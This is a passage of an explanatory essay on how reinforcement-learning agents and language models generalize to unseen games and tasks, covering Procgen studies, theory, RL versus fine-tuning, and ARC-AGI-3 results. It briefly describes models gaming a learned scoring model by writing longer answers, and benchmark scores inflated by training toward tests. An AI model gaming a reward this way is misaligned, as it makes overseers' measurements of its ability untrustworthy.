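| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 6.4 → 2.2 | 3.3 → 1.9 | 5.8 → 2.9 |

On the transfer measure, with blind play as the baseline, PPO keeps 0.15 of its advantage in Maze, LEEP 0.36 and ExpGen 0.72. In Heist, PPO does worse on unseen levels than an agent that can't see. ExpGen trains eleven networks and PPO trains only one, but LEEP's results show that several policies are not enough. LEEP failed in Miner even on the training levels, and in this comparison it did not beat PPO in Dodgeball.

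Exploration does not help in every game. In BigFish, IDAAC scored 18.5 on unseen levels, three times ExpGen's score, probably because the difficulty there is ignoring irrelevant appearances. Training ExpGen's ten policies with IDAAC gave scores of 18.5 in BigFish and 7.8 in Maze, so the two methods solve different problems. No method did well in Dodgeball.

Disagreement between agents also reveals only some kinds of uncertainty. Ten agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would probably all learn to run right, and they would still agree if someone moved the coin.

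### Memory can help an agent memorise

Giving agents a memory, as the guessing game suggests, may not help them generalize. In an experiment in the appendix to *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, an agent with a memory trained on 128 mazes, seeing only its own position and not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of the training mazes, but on unseen mazes it did no better than its random starting policy. It had apparently learned to identify the training maze from its first few moves and then follow the route it knew.

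The exploring agent also had a memory, which it needed to do well in Maze. Adding the same kind of memory to agents trained to find the cheese made them worse on unseen mazes. So whether an agent uses memory to explore or to memorise depends on the reward it is trained on. Changing the reward improved transfer without adding more mazes. This supports the incentive explanation, although exploring is a different task from finding the cheese.

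*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) kept the task the same but varied how much the demonstrators could see. People demonstrated Maze and Heist on 200 levels. Some saw the whole screen, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to search. Networks that could see the whole screen then learned to imitate the demonstrations, and those that imitated the searchers did better on unseen levels. The same happened with a real robot fitting pegs into holes, where the restricted view hid the hole's shape from the demonstrator.

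Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the imitator falls short of the best policy for each task. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \mathcal{E} + \sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the cost of the demonstrator's own imperfect play, $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated, and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on information about the particular task. To halve the second term, one can demonstrate four times as many tasks or cut $I$ to a quarter. Restricting the demonstrator's view can therefore replace some of the variety, as long as the demonstrator can still solve the task.

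### Similar environments can still be hard

If the training and test environments were similar enough, one might expect uncertainty about them to matter little. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) examined this in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* Suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1, episodes last $H$ steps, and two environments share the same states and actions. If their rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ at any step and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, then for every policy

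$$|J_{M_1}(\pi) - J_{M_2}(\pi)| \le (\xi_r + \xi_{tr})\,H$$

When both differences are far smaller than $1/H$, a policy trained in one environment works almost as well in the other. This could happen when the simulator is very accurate and episodes are short. XLand's episodes last 900 steps, so the differences would have to be far below 1/900 per step.

Once the differences are of the order of $1/H$, the problem can become intractable. Malik and colleagues construct environments with identical, deterministic transitions and slightly different rewards. Each is easy to solve by itself, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Even so, finding a policy that does nearly as well on average as the best simple one can take at least on the order of

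$$\min\{|A|^H,\; 2^d\}$$

queries, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the length of the list of numbers describing each state and action. With 4 actions, 20 steps and a long enough list, that is about a trillion. The small differences in reward conceal the one path that works everywhere among all the possible paths. More training environments would not help, because the proof already lets the learner sample as many as it likes for free.

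Malik and colleagues also found that the problem becomes tractable if one policy is nearly optimal in every environment from *every* state, not just from the start. A learner can then choose actions one step at a time, picking the action with the highest achievable return, averaged over the sampled environments. Without this condition, a high return might be achievable in every environment after some action but require a different continuation in each, so the action with the highest average could be the wrong choice. When the environments share deterministic transitions, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with episode length and the number of actions.

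Some real tasks may come close to this condition. When a game shows everything relevant on the screen, the right move for a given screen is mostly the same in every level. But the theorem also requires levels to share their states, and two Procgen levels rarely produce the same picture. The agent would need a description that treats equivalent situations as the same, such as traffic signs that look different across countries but have the same meaning. Malik and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that such a description is rarely available in advance. Their impossibility result is about the worst case, and ordinary games may contain nothing like the hidden path.

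### How much pre-training can help

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates two standards that are easy to confuse. An agent can aim to match the best single policy for all environments on average, or it can aim to match the best policy for the particular environment it is in. Its shortfall under each standard is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[J_M(\pi^*_{\text{avg}}) - J_M(\pi)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[J_M(\pi^*_M) - J_M(\pi)\big]$$

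where $\pi^*_{\text{avg}}$ is the best single policy and $\pi^*_M$ the best policy for environment $M$.

By the first standard, generalization works much as it does in supervised learning. When test environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, Ye and colleagues' algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best single policy using about $n/\varepsilon^2$ training environments, for a suitably smooth network with $n$ weights. Ignoring constants, a million weights and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would require 100 million environments. CoinRun agents needed only about 16,000 levels to almost completely close the gap between training and test performance. The theorem's guarantee doesn't rely on a helpful inductive bias, which real networks evidently have.

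The second standard can be impossible to meet without some interaction at test time. Suppose a corridor has a door at one end and a pit at the other, fog hides both, and the door is equally likely to be at either end. Every policy averages 0.5, however many corridors it trained on, while an agent that knew where the door was would always score 1. Ye and colleagues prove that in some sets of environments every fixed policy falls short in this way. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the same is true of agents that learn only from recordings.

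Now let the agent play $K$ episodes in the test environment and keep learning. Its total regret is the return it loses over those episodes compared with the best policy for that environment. Without pre-training, the usual bound on regret grows like $\sqrt{SAHK}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Ye and colleagues' method reduces this, apart from logarithmic factors, to about

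$$\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})\,K}$$

where $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$ is the smallest number of environments that together account for nearly all the probability. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 25 steps and ten likely environments, the bound falls by a factor of about 100. The method first collects a small set of policies that between them suit nearly every training environment. At test time it tries the most promising policy, drops it if the returns are lower than predicted, and moves on to the next. This is the guessing game's process of elimination, applied to whole policies.

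The advantage can fade over a long deployment. For some sets of environments, as $K$ grows without limit, even perfect knowledge of the distribution can't reduce regret below a sixteenth of what an agent without that knowledge would incur. Pre-training supplies a fixed amount of information, and an agent that plays long enough can learn the rest itself, so pre-training is most valuable when test-time experience is scarce or expensive, as with robots.

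These results assume that training and test environments come from the same distribution, which is true of Procgen's standard test but not of the altered Atari games. A small $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$ is plausible for a robot that meets a few common kinds of floor, but not for Procgen if every seed counts as a separate environment. Ye and colleagues note that counting distinct policies instead might give a much smaller number.

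### What more levels can settle

More varied training can remove the uncertainty when the observation contains the answer but the agent hasn't learned to infer it. With unlimited pictures in the guessing game, the agent would learn the true labels, and repeating the most likely one would be the best policy. The same is true of Maze and the zoo maps. The number of levels needed depends on the agent's inductive bias.

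In the foggy corridor, the observation doesn't contain the answer, so the agent has to find it during the test. The same is true when a floor's slipperiness isn't visible, or when the rules are hidden, as in XLand 2.0. Training on more levels can teach the agent how to find out which kind of floor it is standing on, but can't supply the answer in advance. Cobbe and colleagues' RandomMazes agents learned to search for the exit after training on enough mazes, and AdA learned to experiment by practising on tasks with hidden rules.

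Adapting at test time can greatly increase reward. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a branching search with several equally likely answers. With four candidates, a policy that can't respond to feedback earns an average reward of 1/4, while one that eliminates wrong answers and backtracks earns 1. The ratio between these rewards grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

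This gain depends on receiving feedback and being able to survive a mistake. If the wrong end of the foggy corridor has a wall instead of a pit, an agent can turn round and always reach the door. With a pit, it can't recover from going the wrong way, so neither more training levels nor better exploration can raise its average above 0.5. Safety requirements slow adaptation even when mistakes are easier to recover from. According to a theorem in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), the test-time experience an agent needs in the worst case grows with the inverse square of its starting policy's safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples the experience needed.

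## Judge language models trained by reinforcement learning

Almost all the agents described so far started with random weights, so they learned everything from their training levels. Agents built on language models start with a large network already trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pre-training). Developers then train this network by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The pre-training text covers games, maps, doors and keys, so it gives the network a rough substitute for the experience that people bring to a new game.

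The reinforcement stage works much as it does for a game. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward usually comes once, when a checker marks the finished answer. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the network answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

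Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 each, $A_i$ is +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. GRPO doesn't use a value network, so it avoids the pressure to tell levels apart that Raileanu and Fergus found in PPO.

If every answer a model tries is wrong, training has nothing to reinforce. A network with random weights would practically never solve an algebra problem by chance, so it could train indefinitely without getting a reward. Pre-training makes correct answers likely enough that some appear during training. It also narrows down the actions worth trying, which should reduce the noisy gradients that worried Jang. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) accounted for the need for some correct answers when they chose the science questions for *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General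 Domains*. They had a model answer each question eight times, then dropped those it always got right or always got wrong.

### Reinforcement and imitation under changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to imitate correct answers. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a fairly small open model that reads text and images. After a first round of fine-tuning, they trained one copy with each method, using the same amount of computation for both.

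In one task, the network had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the network had to follow walking directions through a real city, answering with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and with turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Separate tests kept the rules the same and changed what the network saw.

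| Task and change | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards in pictures, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, turns instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, turns instead of compass directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in pictures, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
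| Navigation with images, cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The two rows about turns give the share of individual steps that were right, so they make the network look better than it is. If errors were independent, a network that got 91.8% of steps right would complete about 43% of ten-step routes. The percentages in the last row are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests the test had only about 18 routes.

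The rules never varied during this training, so both explanations would predict failure. The imitating copy did fail, probably because it kept giving compass directions. The reinforced copy improved on every test, even though it too could have done well in training without reading the rule. Both copies practised the same tasks, so the difference must come from how they learned.

This is good evidence that the learning method matters, but the paper's title overstates it. With the new card values, the reinforced copy still failed on about 85% of hands. Most of its advantage over the imitating copy in the first four rows comes from keeping abilities the network already had. Llama's earlier training data almost certainly covered both ways of counting face cards and both ways of giving directions, so the test rules were missing only from the last stage of its training.

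The reinforced copy also practised correcting itself. After a wrong answer, it received the checker's response and could try again with its earlier attempts in view. Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries while keeping the total computation fixed. Training raised the score under the new card values by 5.99 points with ten tries, but by only 0.48 with one. A network that practises responding to feedback learns something it can use under a different rule, as an agent that practises elimination could in the guessing game.

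Reinforcement learning depended heavily on the fine-tuning that came before it. Without this first round, every run failed because the checker couldn't extract an answer from the model's rambling output. Other base models don't need this step. When the first round had gone on too long, the model kept applying the training rule even after reinforcement learning.

Imitation might also do better with different examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. It also cites work in which small models that imitated a stronger model's solutions reasoned better than models trained by reinforcement learning. So the apparent weakness of imitation as an algorithm may come partly from its data.

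### From mathematics to other subjects

Moving from mathematics to another field is a bigger change than altering one rule of a card game. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also trained the same model on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a wide range of fields, whereas those from supervised fine-tuning carried over much less.

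This is a surprising amount of transfer for training that rewarded only mathematics. The transfer probably happens because checking a step, noticing a mistake and starting again are useful in many subjects, and the network had already learned about those subjects in pre-training. An Atari agent has no similar knowledge to apply general habits to.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models could learn the habit without mathematics. They trained base models with 8 and 14 billion weights on open-ended requests, such as writing and conversation, where no program can check the answer. A second language model, which they had trained to predict people's preferences, scored the replies. The models rarely learned to reason step by step. Their answers grew longer instead, apparently because the scoring model gave longer answers higher scores.

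The team then mixed about 36,000 open-ended requests with 304,000 questions in mathematics and science, and penalised answers that ran more than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the reasoning before them. The networks now reasoned on open-ended requests too. On the reasoning tests, they beat a model with 32 billion weights trained only by reinforcement learning.

As with the easier levels in Procgen, the model learned something from the added tasks that it could not learn from the original ones. Zeng and colleagues changed the mixture and the reward, but they didn't vary the number of task types in steps, the way Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of CoinRun levels, so their result can't show how quickly transfer grows with variety or where it levels off.

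### New skills or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a network use what it learned in pre-training more reliably, its success on unseen tasks says little about whether reinforcement learning itself generalises. Yue and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. When a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

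$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the network after pre-training alone) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

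Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more as the number of attempts grew. Training had made the models more likely to produce solutions that they could already find, and less likely to produce some others.

The test is weaker when answers are short, because a model can guess the right number in hundreds of attempts. The finding also depends on how the models were trained. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reported that much longer reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks produced models that solved some problems the base model never solved in any number of attempts, which fits the other evidence on variety. Still, selection accounts for much of what reinforcement learning did in these models.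 The agents in Procgen had to learn from reward what a language model mostly learns from text, so a language model's transfer isn't evidence that the same algorithm would have worked better for the Procgen agents with more levels.

### Sutskever on training for the test

High scores can also give a false impression of transfer if training resembles the test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument to Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. He was puzzled that models could pass very hard tests and still fail at simple things. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

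Sutskever said that pre-training uses all the available text, but reinforcement learning requires people to decide which tasks to build. Companies have teams that make new training environments, and those teams may take inspiration from the tests they want the next model to look good on. Patel remarked that the researchers would then be the real reward hackers.

Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. A model is a more extreme version of the first student, because its developers collect every problem they can find and then generate more.

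The incentive explanation, applied to developers, accounts for part of this. Developers get what they train for, and they didn't train models for work the tests don't cover. Patel suggested adding more kinds of environment as a remedy, but also asked why a model that excels at programming contests doesn't acquire good judgement about code in general. Sutskever's answer is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". On this view, training toward tests causes this harm because models are poor at transferring skills.

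Sutskever suggests that people may have a better way of learning than the models, beyond the head start from evolution that the models' defenders usually cite. He accepts that evolution prepared people for vision and movement, which our ancestors were selected for over hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn to program quickly and reliably, and nobody's ancestors evolved to do that. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, guided by a sense of how well it is going, which Sutskever likens to a very robust value function.

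The argument is weaker than it looks because a new programmer also brings years of other experience. Sutskever gave no measurement of how much worse models generalise, and he declined to discuss the learning principle that might explain the difference. A stronger point is that models had seen vastly more text than any 15-year-old and still made mistakes no 15-year-old would.

### Games that are new to the agent but not to the model

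Sutton thinks language models can't settle the question. He told Patel that they're "not a good way to do science" because nobody knows what information they had beforehand. If a model solves a new problem, it may have generalised, or it may have read something very similar. Failures are just as hard to interpret, since, as Sutskever pointed out, a model's mistake could mean only that its pre-training happened to contain little about that subject.

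SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses the language model Gemini to play three-dimensional games. It sees the screen and presses keys as a person would, and it trained partly on recordings of people playing. In DeepMind's tests on games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, it carried out many more instructions than the first SIMA, which did not use such a model.

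An agent trained from scratch on other games could not have done this in Minecraft. But Gemini was presumably trained on much of the web's plentiful advice about how to play Minecraft, so the game was unseen only in the sense that the agent had not practised it. ASKA is a better test because people have written much less about it, though it shares trees, axes and campfires with many other survival games. SIMA 2 is therefore good evidence that knowledge from text can help an agent act in an unfamiliar game, but weak evidence about how well the agent would do without that knowledge.

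### ARC-AGI-3

A cleaner test would use games that no text describes and that share as little as possible with existing ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 such games, which the foundation built in its own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

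The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity and things that move with a purpose. To check that two games really differed, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

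Only 25 games are public. The designers made the other 110, which are private, harder and different from the public ones, so a system that has practised on the public games still faces an out-of-distribution test. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve them all, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48%.

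The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a good human player needed $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needed $a$, the agent scores

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and the test stops an agent that has used five times the human number. A score of 63% could therefore come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than a person, or from finishing fewer levels perfectly.

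When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows scores on private games since then. ARC Prize gives the GPT-6 results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the November results in the last column in its *Results* table. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November results on the standard setup.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
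|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among only those people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. Instead, once a frontier model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

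This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least for short games with fixed rules. Astra learned unfamiliar rules from less experience of the game than people needed. But its best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester before bonuses, and its earlier training used more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Sutskever could reply that people still learn far more from each hour of experience, but the claim would then be about how much total training a learner needs rather than what it can do in a new situation afterwards.

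### The same weights with a better memory

The table's two columns compare the same models with different kinds of memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the software around the model produced the 99.9%, and that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%.

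That is the right comparison for judging progress between models, but the difference between the setups is more interesting for judging what limits transfer. In the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% with little reasoning allowed and 62.7% with the most. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning, including none. Its weights and the games were the same, so most of the failures in the standard setup came from losing track of what it had already worked out. A person playing the game also remembers their own thoughts between moves, and if they did badly when they had to rely on written notes, nobody would call that poor generalisation.

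Memory mattered for AdA in XLand 2.0 too. Some teams went further and told the models how to investigate. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to its weights. The team ran games with low scores a second time and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without instructions. It invented a compact notation for recording objects and the moves it planned, and when it could run code, it wrote small libraries for individual games. In one maze game it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and for moving guards as it encountered them.

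Instructions from people don't always transfer, though. The foundation hired researchers, who built such systems after seeing three public games, and then tested the systems on the other public games. With one of the systems, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. A strategy that suits some games can be useless in the next, as can one that a policy learned in training.

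Small models can also do well with such help. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays each game by writing and running code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Tufa Labs had won the full competition with a score of 72.56%. Competitors knew the format and had the 25 public games to work with, so their designs contain considerable human knowledge about such games. An off-the-shelf model playing through the standard interface has no such help unless its developers provided it earlier.

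### Practice on similar games

The foundation believes that developers' models practised extensively on its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Those benchmarks used static puzzles in which each colour has a number. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by the correct numbers, although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor gave the code. Even if the private puzzles stay secret, they could lose their value as a test, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model would have little need to generalise.

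ARC-AGI-3 is harder to cover in this way because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but developers can still generate thousands of their own. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, predicted in February 2026 that scores would rise fast if the large companies targeted it, according to a post quoted in a forum thread started by intenex, and scores did rise fast. The foundation's policy is to report scores only for systems without special preparation, but it tests them from outside and can't inspect their training. In its account of GPT-6 Astra, the foundation doesn't say whether the model practised on similar games.

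Held-out games therefore answer half of Sutton's objection. They rule out the possibility that the model had seen the particular game or read how to play it, which is more than SIMA 2's test on Minecraft could do. But they can't show whether the model worked out new games with a general ability or had practised on so many similar ones that the private games contained little that was new to it.

Whether or not Astra had practised on thousands of generated games, its success counts against a fundamental limit on what a trained network can do in an unfamiliar game. If it had, its success would repeat AdA's result on a larger scale. If it had not, then text, mathematics and programming were enough to prepare it, and the transfer was greater. Incentive and practice explain the first case well, but in the second they explain only why the model reasons carefully, and pre-training has to explain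 the rest.

Repeating the CoinRun experiment with a language model would separate the two. Researchers would take an open model whose training text is public and train copies of it on no games, a hundred games and ten thousand games, using the same algorithm and amount of computation. They would then test every copy on the private games, with the same memory. A copy of the same network with random weights would show how much the text had contributed. The copy trained on no games would be the most informative, because any skill it showed could not have come from practice on anything similar, except for whatever was in the text, which the researchers could search.

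Even a clear result would cover only a narrow kind of novelty. The games are deterministic, have definite goals and can be finished in about 20 minutes, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In Sutskever's example, a programmer goes back and forth between two bugs in somebody else's code, where the rules aren't fixed and nothing shows when the work is finished.
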